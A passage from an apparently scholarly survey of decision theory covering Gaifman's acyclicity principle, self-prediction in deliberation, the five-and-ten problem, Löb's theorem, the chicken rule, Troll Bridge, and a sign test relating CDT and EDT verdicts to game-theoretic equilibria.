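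Some people told Gaifman that the promise makes the game inconsistent, because Adam will win the most money if and only if he doesn't try to. He replies that this would follow only if a rational Adam could get the $100. Since he can't, $20 is the most he can rationally aim for, and he gets it.

### The Rational Man

In the *Rational Man*, Mr Z. promises Adam the $100 for acting rationally. Adam takes both boxes, expects $120 and gets it. There is no contradiction, but the bonus still gives him no extra reason to take both. Suppose the second box is locked and a locksmith will open it for $11. Adam should not pay $11 to get $10. If he pays because he thinks the $100 depends on it, he acts irrationally and loses the bonus.

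The corresponding sentence is "This sentence is true", which leads to no contradiction but gives us nothing to check. Gaifman takes this as evidence that the fault in both puzzles is their circularity, whether or not it produces a contradiction.

### Cassandra and Jonah

The Irrational Man depends on a promise nobody is likely to make, whereas *Cassandra's paradox* needs only an adviser with a good record. Clive asks Eve to lend him $1,000 and promises to return it in a couple of weeks with $500 interest. Cassandra, who is known for predicting people's behaviour, warns Eve that Clive will probably not keep his promise. She also predicts that Eve will lend him the money anyway, and Eve learns of this prediction.

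| What happens if Eve lends the money | Utility | Eve's probability | Cassandra's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clive repays it with the interest | 13 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Clive repays it without the interest | 7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Eve loses the money | −16 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Declining is worth 0. Lending is worth 8.9 by Eve's own probabilities and −3.3 by Cassandra's. Eve averages the two, giving Cassandra a weight w that reflects her record:

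U(lend) = 8.9 × (1 − w) − 3.3 × w = 8.9 − 12.2 × w

Eve starts by giving Cassandra a weight of 0.8, so lending is worth −0.86 and she should decline. But if she declines, she proves Cassandra wrong. Suppose this lowers Cassandra's weight to 0.7. Lending is then worth +0.36, so Eve should have lent the money. If she does lend it, Cassandra has made another correct prediction and deserves a weight above 0.8, so lending is worth even less than −0.86.

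Eve can get into the same trouble without calculating expected values. Suppose her rule is to follow the advice of anyone who has been right at least 80% of the time in five or more predictions, and otherwise to follow her own inclination, which is to lend. Cassandra has been right seven times out of eight. If Eve lends, Cassandra's record improves to eight out of nine, or 89%, and Eve has ignored an expert. If she declines, it falls to seven out of nine, or 78%, so Cassandra no longer counts as an expert and Eve should have followed her inclination.

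Gaifman thinks Eve cannot use Cassandra's advice to make a choice and, in the same deliberation, use that choice as evidence of how good the advice is. In his view, she should keep the weight at 0.8, ignore the prediction about herself and decline. She can count the failed prediction against Cassandra next time. Graded ratifiability also favours declining, but doesn't require Eve to ignore the prediction. If she declines, she will then judge lending better by 0.36, while if she lends, she will judge declining better by more than 0.86. So a person can agree with Gaifman that Eve should decline and still think the prediction is relevant.

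Jonah, Cassandra's opposite, gives advice and adds that he knows the listener will take it. Anyone who takes it proves him right again, which seems to be a further reason for having taken it. Gaifman rejects this reason too, even where it would have been decisive.

### The acyclicity principle

Under Gaifman's general rule, the *acyclicity principle*, an agent's reasons for choosing an option may refer to any of the available options, but not to her choosing one of them. An exception is *signalling*, where she chooses something partly so that someone else will know she chose it. For example, a man may meet a friend at the airport, although she doesn't need his help, to show her that he wanted to come. Adam can even get the $100 by signalling, taking one box to look irrational, if Mr Z. secretly plans to reward irrationality, is not a perfect judge of it, and doesn't realise that Adam has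 found out about the plan.

Mr Z. could also offer someone $100 for doing a certain thing, which is an ordinary incentive. If he offers it for *choosing* to do the thing, Gaifman thinks all she can do is do it in a way that convinces him she meant to. If he had a device that read her intentions, it would make no sense to ask her to form the intention just to have it. Kavka takes a similar view of the toxin puzzle, where the billionaire has such a device.

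If a reason depends on how likely the agent is to choose an option, it refers to her choosing that option. Gaifman therefore concludes that she may not estimate this probability while deliberating. Spohn had already argued in the 1970s that people should not assign probabilities to acts they are deciding about. Isaac Levi argued that a deliberating agent cannot know what she will choose, a view he summed up in the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction.

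Gaifman's principle also restricts the agent's other credences. If she thinks her choice has no bearing on some fact, her credence in that fact must be the same whichever option she supposes she chooses. Otherwise she could work out a probability for her choice from these credences. Suppose her credence that Newcomb's million is in the box is 0.5, but only 0.01 given that she takes both boxes. Then she must be at least 49% confident that she will take only one.

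Gaifman takes one box, although this rule might seem to favour taking both, since the choice does not affect what is already in them. He imagines that Eve has watched the game many times, and that people have nearly always found the large sum when they took one box and nearly always missed it when they took two. He thinks that she then can't honestly say her choice has no bearing on what she will find, even though she has no idea how it could. He also rejects Lewis's excuse that the game is rigged against people like him. If a game favours the stupid or the reckless, others can do nothing about it, but anyone can take one box. The rule therefore does not settle Newcomb's problem, because Eve can apply it only after she has decided whether her choice has a bearing on the contents, and causal and evidential theorists disagree about that.

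He is less impressed by the argument that two identical prisoners should both stay silent because they reason alike. If each can rely on the other to reach that conclusion, each would do better to confess. Similarity alone also does not make their choices correlated. Two identical coins tossed in separate rooms land heads equally often in the long run, but the result of one toss is no evidence about the other.

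### Whether a deliberator can predict herself

The ban is partly right. White, in *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, gives the example of someone wondering whether to get up. Thinking that she will probably stay in bed gives her no reason to stay there or to get up. She can make the prediction false by getting up.

It doesn't follow that she can't have the credence. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, defends such credences against a series of arguments. Spohn had argued that a person's bets could not reveal them, because someone offered a bet on her own act looks only at the prize, and if it is large enough she takes the bet and performs the act. Hájek replies that this is a problem with using bets to measure credence. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so.

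Levi's main argument is that an agent who assigned these probabilities would have to be certain that she would choose rationally. She would then regard only the rational options as possible, and the rules of rational choice would have nothing left to exclude. Hájek answers that a rational person may well doubt that she will choose rationally. Even if she is certain that she will, she may have to deliberate to find out which option is rational.

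He also thinks the ban has odd consequences. A person wondering what to drink with dinner can surely judge that she is more likely to order red wine than a shot of petrol. If she thought this in the afternoon, it would be strange for her credences to vanish when she opened the menu and return when she had ordered, since neither event need give her evidence against them. The ban would also rule out credences about other subjects. Suppose a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If the ban forbids him to have a credence that he will go there, it also forbids him to have one that she will worry.

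Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, grants that Hájek defeats some of the arguments, but thinks he misses the most plausible version of the view and a real puzzle behind it. She describes the view as a claim about whether a deliberator may take into account evidence of what she is likely to do, so a person could have a credence about her choice and still have to set it aside. Liu and Price (2018), in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, argue that the ban holds if we define credence by what people are disposed to do, as Frank Ramsey did, but fails if we trivially extend that definition. They think that Joyce, who rejects the ban, disagrees with its defenders mainly about how to use words such as "intention" and "belief".

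In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) argues that even complete confidence about what you will do need not prevent you from deciding to do it. Whether I will go for a walk and whether to go for a walk are different questions, and different reasons bear on them. She imagines paying neuroscientists to make sure she decides to go walking at 7:30 every morning. One cold morning she decides to stay on the couch, though she still expects them to change her mind. At 7:30 she thinks she may as well go. She was confident all along that she would decide to walk, and she still had to decide. This is a good counterexample to the claim that nobody can decide to do what she already expects to do, but the example leaves open whether her expectation could be a reason for the decision.

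Joyce thinks the danger of bad reasoning is no argument for banning people from assigning probabilities to their own acts. Nobody should reason "I will probably do this, so I should", but an act's own probability does not appear in the formulas for its U-value or V-value. In the blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), Askell doubts that such reasoning is always bad. Her example is Bob, who enjoys defying predictions. If someone tells him that he is at least 50% likely to do something, he doesn't do it, and if they tell him that he is less likely than that, he does. No machine can show Bob its forecast and be right about him, just as no program can determine whether every program will eventually stop. (Programs that reason about their own choices raise a similar problem.) If Bob also enjoys defying his own predictions, then expecting to do one thing seems to be a good reason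 for him to do something else. Gaifman allows a person to choose something in order to surprise a friend, but he treats someone who signals to herself as two people. It is hard to see why Bob's pleasure should count only if somebody else is watching.

### What a ban would do to the other puzzles

Even if the formula for U contains no act probabilities, they matter whenever the agent's choice is evidence about the state. In Death in Damascus, the man's credence about where Death is depends on how likely he thinks he is to stay. If he is not allowed a credence that he will stay, he has no credence about Death's location to put into the formula, and he cannot use CDT to choose. Hájek counts this as a reason to reject the ban on act credences.

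A ban would also remove most of the causal theorist's replies. Skyrms's model of deliberation, which Khan also uses, Arntzenius's mixed decisions, and Joyce's answer to the Psychopath Button all rely on the agent's credences about her own acts. But a ban would support causal theorists' reply to the Frustrater, which is that the agent should have no precise credence about what he predicted. She could no longer work one out from her own inclinations.

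EDT and graded ratifiability would do better, since they require only the agent's credences in the states given each option. She can have these without assigning probabilities to her acts if conditional credences are basic, as Hájek himself would prefer. A predictor could also still have a record of accuracy. Neal, for example, defines the predictor's accuracy using the probabilities of an outside observer, who can base them on the results of earlier predictions.

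Gaifman's stronger rule would change more, because if the man in Damascus thinks his choice has no bearing on Death's appointment, his credence about the appointment must stay the same whichever city he supposes he chooses. U and V are then equal, and their ranking of the two cities no longer changes as he deliberates. This ends his indecision, but only because he ignores the evidence in Death's record about people who make the same choice.

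Neither rule affects predictions of later choices. White points out that someone deciding whether to ring her mother can take into account that she herself will probably say something cruel once they are talking. The agent in Two Rooms can still expect to take one of the Frustrater's boxes if she enters Room 2, and the buyer in the adversarial offer can still expect on Monday to buy a box on Tuesday. A causal theorist who accepts the ban therefore still has to explain why she would pay to avoid her own future choices.

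### True dilemmas and an endless sequence

Gaifman avoids contradiction by keeping the promise out of Adam's reasoning, but the logician Graham Priest accepts some contradictions. He defends *dialetheism*, the view that some statements are both true and false. In *Rational Dilemmas* (2002), Priest argued that rationality can require a person to do incompatible things. *Embracing Epistemic Dilemmas* (Christensen 2021) cites him as finding such a dilemma in Newcomb's problem. Priest's dilemmas differ from Harper's, which come from instability.

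A dialetheist could say that taking one box is both rational and irrational for Adam. This fits the arguments on each side and needs no rule about what he may consider. But it doesn't settle what Adam should do. Nor does it settle whether Mr Z. should pay, since he can't both hand over the $100 and keep it.

Similar puzzles arise for belief, where nobody has to choose between options. Christensen mentions the proposition R, "I reject R". Anyone who rejects R makes it true and so rejects a truth, while anyone who doesn't reject it fails to reject a falsehood. Caie's *Paradox and Belief* (2011) shows that some very plausible rules for rational belief are inconsistent in classical logic. He argues that someone who gives up classical logic because of the Liar should also give it up for some claims about what a rational person believes. If he is right, the choice between Gaifman's approach and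 Priest's depends partly on how one treats the Liar.

The puzzle in Bacon's *A paradox for supertask decision makers* (2011) is harder for Gaifman to exclude because it is not circular. Bacon adapts Stephen Yablo's paradox about an endless series of sentences, each stating that all the later ones are untrue. No sentence refers to itself, but there is no consistent way to assign truth and falsity to them.

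In one possible version for choices, an agent can press a button one hour after noon, half an hour after noon, a third of an hour after noon, and so on. There is no first choice, because infinitely many others come before each one. At each time, she gets a dollar for pressing if she has never pressed before, and a dollar for not pressing if she has. Each choice is easy, because she only needs to remember whether she has pressed before.

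Yet she can't get the dollar every time. Suppose she does, and that she presses at some point. Then she had never pressed before. This means she had not pressed before the previous choice either, so she should have pressed then, and she missed a dollar by not doing so. If she never presses, she misses a dollar every time.

Gaifman's principle permits all of the agent's reasons, since it lets her refer freely to her past choices. Bacon concludes that rationality can require a person to do something at each point without requiring her to do it at all of them.

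## The five-and-ten problem, where an agent reasons about its own program

Gaifman's acyclicity principle stops a deliberator from using her own choice as a premise. A program that can read its own code has no such restriction unless someone builds one in, so it can reason its way to an absurd choice. In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent that wants only money may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a program that carefully works out what each choice would bring and then takes the $5. They don't expect anyone to build AI systems this way, but they use the example because it isolates the puzzle of how any agent can consider acts it will not perform.

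### How the program goes wrong

The program has access to its own code and to the code of its environment, which simply pays out whichever bill it takes. It spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of this form:

If I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y.

Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If the program finds a proof of such a sentence in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Since the $10 bill is worth more, one would expect the program to find no such proof.

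The trouble comes from how formal logic treats the word "if". A statement of the form "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Suppose a woman says that if it rains tomorrow, she will bring an umbrella. If tomorrow is dry, she has said nothing false, whether or not she brings it. In the same way, if the program is going to take the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true because its first half is false.

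Let P be the sentence "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". The program can now reason about itself as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable and that my search finds the proof.
2. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so I take the $5.
3. I then get $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. I don't take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.

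This does not yet show that P is provable. The missing step is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If a system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can prove P. With □P standing for "P is provable", the theorem is:

□(□P → P) → □P

The program can establish step 5 by inspecting its own code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. It finds the proof and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof *spurious*. Further thought will not correct the mistake, because P is true of a program that takes the $5.

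### What the derivation assumes

Löb's theorem is surprising because one might expect a good system to prove, of every sentence, that it is true if provable. In fact a system of the relevant kind can prove this only of sentences that it can prove anyway. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a textbook chapter, lists the three conditions that the system must meet:

- If it proves A, it also proves that A is provable.
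- It proves that if A and "if A, then B" are both provable, B is provable too.
- It proves that if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable.

The proof of the theorem uses a relative of the Liar, a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". By the three conditions, if L is provable, then P is provable too. If the system can also prove that P is true whenever P is provable, it can conclude that P is true if L is provable. This conclusion is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L. L is therefore provable, and P follows.

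The derivation also requires the agent to know its own code, search for long enough to find the spurious proof, and know enough about its search to predict that it will act on that proof. The version above favours the $5, because the agent takes it on finding any proof in its favour and takes the $10 only by default. A forum post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, objects that an agent built to look for one arbitrary sentence is no longer trying to maximise anything. The objection is fair for a program that looks only for P, but more even-handed programs can fail too.

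Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, studies one of these. For each act, his agent tests possible payoffs in a fixed order and stores the first one it can prove. It checks this with an *oracle*, an imaginary device that reveals whether any given sentence is provable. The agent then takes the act with the highest stored payoff. A tie goes to the higher-numbered act, which here can be taking the $10. His theorem implies that the agent takes the $5 if the first payoff it tests is $5 for the $5 bill and $0 for the $10 bill. If it tests $0 first for both, it takes the $10, but only after proving that the $5 bill would be worth nothing.

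Testing short proofs first helps in the simplest case, because the proof that each bill pays its face value is very short. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) points out that a long calculation before the larger payout would lengthen the proof of that payout while barely lengthening the spurious proof. The spurious proof can ignore that part of the environment because the agent never reaches it.

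### Taking whatever it proves it will not take

Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) uses a repair that Vladimir Nesov suggested. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether there is a proof that it will not take some act. If there is, it takes that act immediately. People call this "playing chicken with the universe", or the *chicken rule*.

To see why the chicken rule works, suppose the agent's system proved that taking the $10 yields nothing. The system also proves, from the environment's code, that taking the $10 yields $10. Both can be true only if the agent doesn't take the $10, so the system would prove that the agent doesn't take it. The chicken rule would then make the agent take the $10, and the system would have proved something false. So a system that proves only truths can't produce the spurious proof that taking the $10 yields nothing.

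Slepnev applies the rule to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor runs the agent's code. The agent proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so it takes one. Functional decision theory uses claims about what would happen if a procedure had a different output, and his model gives those claims an exact meaning in simple cases like this.

The drawback of the chicken rule is that the agent has to make sure it can never prove in advance what it will do. Benson-Tilsen describes this as sabotage, and doubts whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. But he also proves that the kind of agent he studies has no real alternative. The only search order that guarantees the best act starts, for each act, with a payoff at least as good as any possible one, and this has the same effect as the chicken rule.

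*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that the rule fails to block some spurious proofs. It describes an agent that always pictures a number before choosing it. From a brain scan, we might prove that the agent will picture 5 without first proving that it will choose 5. Supposing that it chooses 10 would then produce a contradiction, and any payoff follows from a contradiction. But the same facts imply that it will not choose 10, so an agent with an oracle would notice this and take the $10, as the rule requires. The objection therefore applies only to agents that cannot check everything provable.

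### Acting at random

Another repair is to keep the agent uncertain about what it will do, but uncertainty alone is not enough. Demski and Garrabrant show this with a robot that nearly always turns left. It would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and that damage would cause many other problems. The robot therefore expects turning right to go badly, and it may turn left for that reason alone, regardless of what lies to the right.

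The agent can instead make itself try each act occasionally, at moments it cannot predict. This is called *epsilon-exploration*, after the Greek letter often used for a small number. An agent that faces the two bills many times will then learn from experience what each one is worth. If it picks a bill at random 2% of the time, it takes the $5 in 1% of rounds and gives up an average of five cents a round.

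Exploration is more dangerous when mistakes are permanent. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski notes that an agent who explores forever would eventually press a button that destroyed the world. Exploration can also mislead the agent. Suppose it applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. Stealing once at random might benefit the agent, because the interviewer could not predict the theft or might not bother to punish an isolated lapse. But the interviewer would not hire an agent that was disposed to steal. The agent needs to know the value of having that disposition, and exploration only teaches it the value of an unexpected theft.

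### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge* is a problem for both repairs. It began as an abstract example by Sam Eisenstat. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, one act pays 10 if standard arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not, while the other act always pays 5. In the version Demski popularized, an agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying put. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. To make "a bad reason" exact, suppose first that the troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses and its logic is inconsistent.

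The agent crosses only if it proves that crossing pays 10. It can reason like this:

1. Suppose it is provable that if I cross, I get −10.
2. Suppose also that I cross. Then I must have proved that if I cross, I get 10.
3. The two proofs together imply that I don't cross. But my logic can also verify that I do, so it is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
5. So if it is provable that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10.

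By Löb's theorem, the agent can now prove that crossing yields −10, so it doesn't cross. But if its logic is consistent, the troll would have let it cross unharmed.

An agent that acts only on proof has some excuse for staying, since a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. An agent that weighs risks has less excuse, because if it were 99% confident that its logic was consistent, crossing would seem to be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. Suppose, however, that it is certain of whatever it can prove, and follows a version of the chicken rule by crossing if its credence that it will cross is 0. The troll now counts crossing under that rule as crossing for a bad reason. If the agent could prove that crossing yields −10, it would prefer to stay, so it could cross only under the rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. Löb's theorem applies again, and the agent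 becomes certain that crossing yields −10. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion left it only a millionth of a unit worse off than staying.

Exploration does not help, because the troll can count a random crossing as a bad reason too. Demski thinks an agent that gradually learns which logical claims to believe might cross safely for a long time, then stop when it found the proof. An agent that learns only from rewards, without reasoning logically, can avoid this. If it starts out optimistic, it will keep crossing, and if the troll's punishments deter it, that is partly because of its initial beliefs.

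### Causal and evidential versions of the agent

Demski sees Troll Bridge as an improved version of the smoking lesion problem. Crossing is a sign of a fault in the agent's logic, as smoking is a sign of the gene, but it does not cause the fault. An EDT-like agent judges an act by adding it to its existing beliefs and working out what follows. Once it has the proof, V(cross) is −10 and V(stay) is 0, so it stays. Noticing an urge does not change its choice, because it expects the bad outcome on the basis of a proof about its own code.

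A CDT-like agent has separate estimates of what would happen if it crossed, which need not follow from what it can prove about crossing. If it treats the consistency of its logic as a state that crossing does not affect, and its credence in that state is c, then:

U(cross) = 10 × c − 10 × (1 − c) = 20 × c − 10

This is positive whenever c is above one half. The agent may therefore cross for a good reason, even if we suppose that "if I cross, I get −10" is provable. Step 5 no longer follows, so the argument can't apply Löb's theorem.

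This seems to favor CDT, and Eisenstat first presented it that way. Demski disagrees because he thinks any agent whose causal estimates differ from its conditional ones is open to a Dutch book. He proposes that the two kinds of estimate should come from different sources but agree in every situation that actually arises. In Troll Bridge, both would put the value of crossing at 10. They would differ only inside the argument, where the agent supposes that crossing is provably bad. There the causal estimate stays at 10, so the agent crosses safely and the argument fails. The agent then never has to lower its actual conditional estimate, so a bookmaker has no difference to exploit.

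The proposal would handle both problems, but Demski had not worked out a theory that produces the agreement. Experience alone may not produce it. Suppose an agent repeatedly faces a perfect Newcomb predictor, with $1 in the small box and up to $10 in the large one. If it takes only the large box and finds $10, it can conclude that taking both would have paid $11. Since it did not take both, nothing it sees in that round can correct this belief.

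### Beliefs that make themselves true

People face a milder form of the same circularity. *On decision-prediction fixed points* discusses beliefs about one's own conduct that are true because one holds them. For example, someone who thinks she can improve at something practises and gets better, while someone who doubts it doesn't try. Under CDT, Amelia's confidence that she will take an envelope similarly gives her a reason to take it. The post recommends choosing the most productive of these beliefs, much as Schwarz would choose the best ratifiable option. This is good advice for someone who can compare them, but the five-and-ten program can't, because by the time it compares the bills it has proved that the better one is worthless.

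A predictor who announces predictions can exploit such beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if an agent would fulfil whichever of several predictions it heard, the predictor can control the agent by choosing which one to announce. The agent can defend itself by choosing well how it would respond to each prediction, for example by defying whatever it hears, as Askell's Bob does.

The wiki entry *5 and 10* puts the program's mistake in everyday terms: I care only about money, so if I choose the $5, it must be more money than the $10, and therefore I should choose it. Nobody reasons this way, although people do make strange predictions about acts they have ruled out. Someone who is sure she will take the $10 may think she would have to be blind to take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant observe that this does her no harm, because she still ranks the bills correctly. They think people are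 doing something right here that nobody has yet formalised.

One difference is that a person who asks what the $10 would bring doesn't accept "nothing" as an answer merely because she isn't going to take it. Another comes from Löb's theorem. A patient may know that she would recover if she believed she would, and still not believe it. But if a system meets Löb's three conditions and proves that a sentence would be true if provable, it can also prove the sentence.

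Reasoning with probabilities avoids some of these difficulties. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the theorem is not an obstacle for probabilistic agents in the related problem of whether an agent will preserve its own properties over time. But probabilities are not enough in Troll Bridge if the agent is certain of everything it proves. The theorem also applies to more than programs that search for proofs. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and philosophers use to model ordinary reasoners, also meet the three conditions and become inconsistent once they allow self-referring sentences. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid the theorem.

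## What the cases have in common

The cases so far involve predictors, genes, letters and trolls, but many of their differences can be described with two numbers. When an agent has two options and there are two possible states, CDT's verdict depends on how much better one option is than the other in each state. The signs of those two numbers determine whether the verdict can change with what she expects to do.

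### The sign test

Suppose that an agent must choose a or b and is certain that a predictor foresaw her choice. Let c be her credence that she will choose a, which is then also her credence that he predicted a. Write g₁ for the lead of a over b if he predicted a, and g₂ for its lead if he predicted b:

g₁ = v(a, he predicted a) − v(b, he predicted a)

g₂ = v(a, he predicted b) − v(b, he predicted b)

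U weights each lead by her credence in the state, so:

U(a) − U(b) = c × g₁ + (1 − c) × g₂

If both leads are positive, a dominates b, and c makes no difference. If g₁ is negative and g₂ positive, a looks better only while she thinks she is unlikely to choose it, so each choice undermines itself. If g₁ is positive and g₂ negative, each choice supports itself. When the signs differ, the two U-values are equal at a balance point:

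c = g₂ ÷ (g₂ − g₁)

| Problem | Option a | Option b | g₁ | g₂ | Balance point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | 1,000 | 1,000 | None |
| Death in Damascus, uneven | Stay | Leave | −9 | 11 | 0.55 |
| Psychopath Button | Press | Refrain | −90 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Amelia's envelopes | a | b | 1 | −2 | 2/3 |

In the Psychopath Button, the states are whether or not Paul is a psychopath, and the table treats his choice as perfect evidence of which is true. The signs also determine how many options are ratifiable. Newcomb's problem has one, Death in Damascus and the Psychopath Button have none, and Amelia's choice has two.

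Whether an agent drifts towards her balance point or away from it as she deliberates depends on the case. Skyrms describes a Mean Demon who makes the agent lose 50 if he foresees that she will take one option and 100 if he foresees that she will take the other. Her leads are −50 and 100, so her balance point is 2/3, the same as Amelia's. But she drifts towards it, while Amelia drifts away from it.

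If the predictor is fallible, the leads to compare are the ones the agent expects on the supposition that she makes each choice. Let r be the chance that he is right, whichever option she chooses:

Lead of a, supposing she chooses a = r × g₁ + (1 − r) × g₂

Lead of a, supposing she chooses b = (1 − r) × g₁ + r × g₂

If Death is right 90% of the time, staying in Damascus has leads of −7 and 9, and the balance point moves from 0.55 to 0.5625. When the predictor's accuracy, r, is above one half, the two leads have different signs only if r is greater than both the original balance point and one minus that point. So Death must be right more than 55% of the time to make the man's decision unstable, and Amelia's godfather must be right more than two thirds of the time for her choice to support itself. With less accurate predictors, the man should stay and Amelia should take b, whatever they expect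 to do.

These leads also explain why graded ratifiability gives steady advice. With two options, it favours a when the leads add up to more than zero, which is exactly when a has the higher U-value for an agent evenly divided between a and b (c = 1/2). So it always recommends what CDT would recommend to that agent.

EDT is stable for a different reason. If the predictor is certain to be right, then:

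V(a) − V(b) = v(a, he predicted a) − v(b, he predicted b)

This formula does not contain c, because EDT compares only the outcomes in which the predictor is right. Adding a fixed sum to every outcome in one state changes neither g₁ nor g₂, but it can reverse EDT's verdict. The million in Newcomb's problem is such a sum, since the agent gets it in that state whether she takes one box or two. Without it, both theories would recommend taking both boxes. Game theorists, like causal theorists, disregard such sums. *Evolutionary games on graphs* explains that adding a constant to a player's payoffs for one of her opponent's moves leaves the equilibria of a game unchanged.

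### Decision dependence and games

Hare and Hedden use the term *decision dependence* for the view that what a person ought to do can depend on what she believes she will do. They use "ought" relative to her beliefs, so a hungry guest who has no idea that the hors d'oeuvres carry botulism ought to eat them. The decisions that Hare and Hedden call self-frustrating and self-reinforcing are the two cases in which g₁ and g₂ have different signs.

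In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco argues that decision dependence follows from CDT's formula together with Jeffrey conditioning, a rule for adjusting other credences when one changes while keeping conditional credences fixed. When the agent becomes more confident that she will choose a, the rule makes her more confident that the predictor foresaw a, and U is calculated with that new credence. A causal theorist who wants to avoid the dependence therefore has to change the formula, the updating rule, or what the agent may believe about her own choice.

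Game theory has the same three-way division. *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (2025) sorts games with two players and two moves into dominance, coordination and anti-coordination games. The payoffs in Newcomb's problem have the same order as those in the prisoner's dilemma, a dominance game. Amelia's payoffs are those of a coordination game, in which both players want to make matching moves. Paul's are nearly those of the hawk–dove game, an anti-coordination game in which aggression works well against a meek opponent but is disastrous against another aggressor. Two players can settle that game if one acts as the hawk and the other as the dove. Paul cannot split the roles this way, because he expects to be a psychopath if he presses and not to be one if he refrains.

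Skyrms explicitly connects ratifiability with equilibrium. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player would do better by changing only her own move. Robert Aumann argued in 1987 that players who all know that everyone will maximise expected utility must be in a *correlated equilibrium*. This is a more general state in which no player would want to change her move if someone told her privately what it was going to be. Skyrms shows that the argument depends on each player knowing that she will choose a ratifiable act. If the players have the same credences and already know what they will do, the result is a Nash equilibrium.

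Two of the standards that game theorists use to choose between equilibria match two of the decision theories. A move is *risk-dominant* if it does better against an opponent who is equally likely to make either move, and graded ratifiability selects options in the same way. EDT instead favours the equilibrium that pays the agent most. Both standards select b for Amelia, but *Evolutionary games on graphs* notes that risk dominance can conflict with efficiency. They conflict in the earlier case where a predictor either puts $10,000 in box A, or puts $1,000 in box B and pays a million into the agent's bank account. Taking A rather than B gains the agent $10,000 in the first situation and loses $1,000 in the second, so A is risk-dominant, but B pays more when the predictor is right. The payoffs are ranked as in the *stag hunt*, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each settle for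 a hare.

EDT also resembles the reasoning of a player who moves first and knows that her opponent will see her move before responding. Skyrms credits Bernard Walliser with noticing this link to the Stackelberg equilibrium in economics. Causal theorists would reply that Newcomb's predictor has already moved before the agent chooses.

Cases like Amelia's also limit how far the tickle defence can reconcile the two theories. Skyrms proves that no coherent process of deliberation in which conditional credences change continuously will make U and V agree at the end from every starting point. His example is a Nice Demon with the same payoffs as Amelia's godfather. The agent starts out certain that the demon foresaw her choice and 90% confident that she will take the option worth 1. If thinking alone made her doubt the demon, a bettor could exploit her, because she would give away a bet that the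 demon was wrong and then pay to get it back once she had doubts. So V stays at 1 for that option and 2 for the other. Yet once she has settled on the option worth 1, its U-value is 1 and the other's is 0. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, someone who knows that she will choose a ratifiable option already knows that she will take both boxes, so the conflict disappears.

### The cases side by side

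The last column shows whether CDT's verdict stays the same whatever the agent expects to do. The figures assume the payoffs and credences given earlier.

| Case | What links the choice to the state | CDT | EDT | Stable for CDT? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | A forecast | Both boxes | One box | Yes |
| Smoking lesion | A gene | Smoke | Abstain | Yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a copy | The same way of deciding | Confess | Stay silent | Yes |
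| Death in Damascus, uneven | A forecast | Leave if over 56% sure of staying, otherwise stay | Stay | No |
| Psychopath Button | A character trait | Press if under 7% sure of pressing, otherwise refrain | Refrain | No |
| Murder Lesion | A brain lesion | Shoot, unless she thinks it too likely that she will | Don't shoot | No |
| Frustrater | A forecast | The box she is less likely to take | Envelope | No |
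| Adversarial Offer | A forecast | Buy the box she is less likely to buy | Decline | No |
| Amelia's envelopes | A forecast | a if over two-thirds sure of taking a, otherwise b | b | No |
| Utility Cycle | A forecast | Depends on all three credences | Any box | No |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | A forecast before the rescue | Refuse to pay | Refuse to pay | Yes |
| Transparent boxes, million visible | A forecast | Both boxes | Both boxes | Yes |
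| Counterfactual mugging, after heads | A forecast | Refuse to pay | Refuse to pay | Yes |
| Bomb | A simulation | Right | Right | Yes |
| XOR Blackmail | The rule for sending the letter | Refuse to pay | Pay | Yes |
| Irrational Man | A promise about rationality | No settled verdict | No settled verdict | No |
| Troll Bridge | Proofs about the agent's own program | Cross, if it trusts its logic | Stay | Yes |

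Forecasts and medical conditions can each produce stable or unstable decisions. The smoking lesion differs from the Murder Lesion in its payoffs. Smoking is worth one extra unit with or without the gene, whereas shooting is good without the lesion and bad with it. The order of the choices can matter too. In Newcomb Insurance, taking one box has leads of −100 and 100 for an agent who chooses a whole plan, but 100 and −100 for one who chooses in steps.

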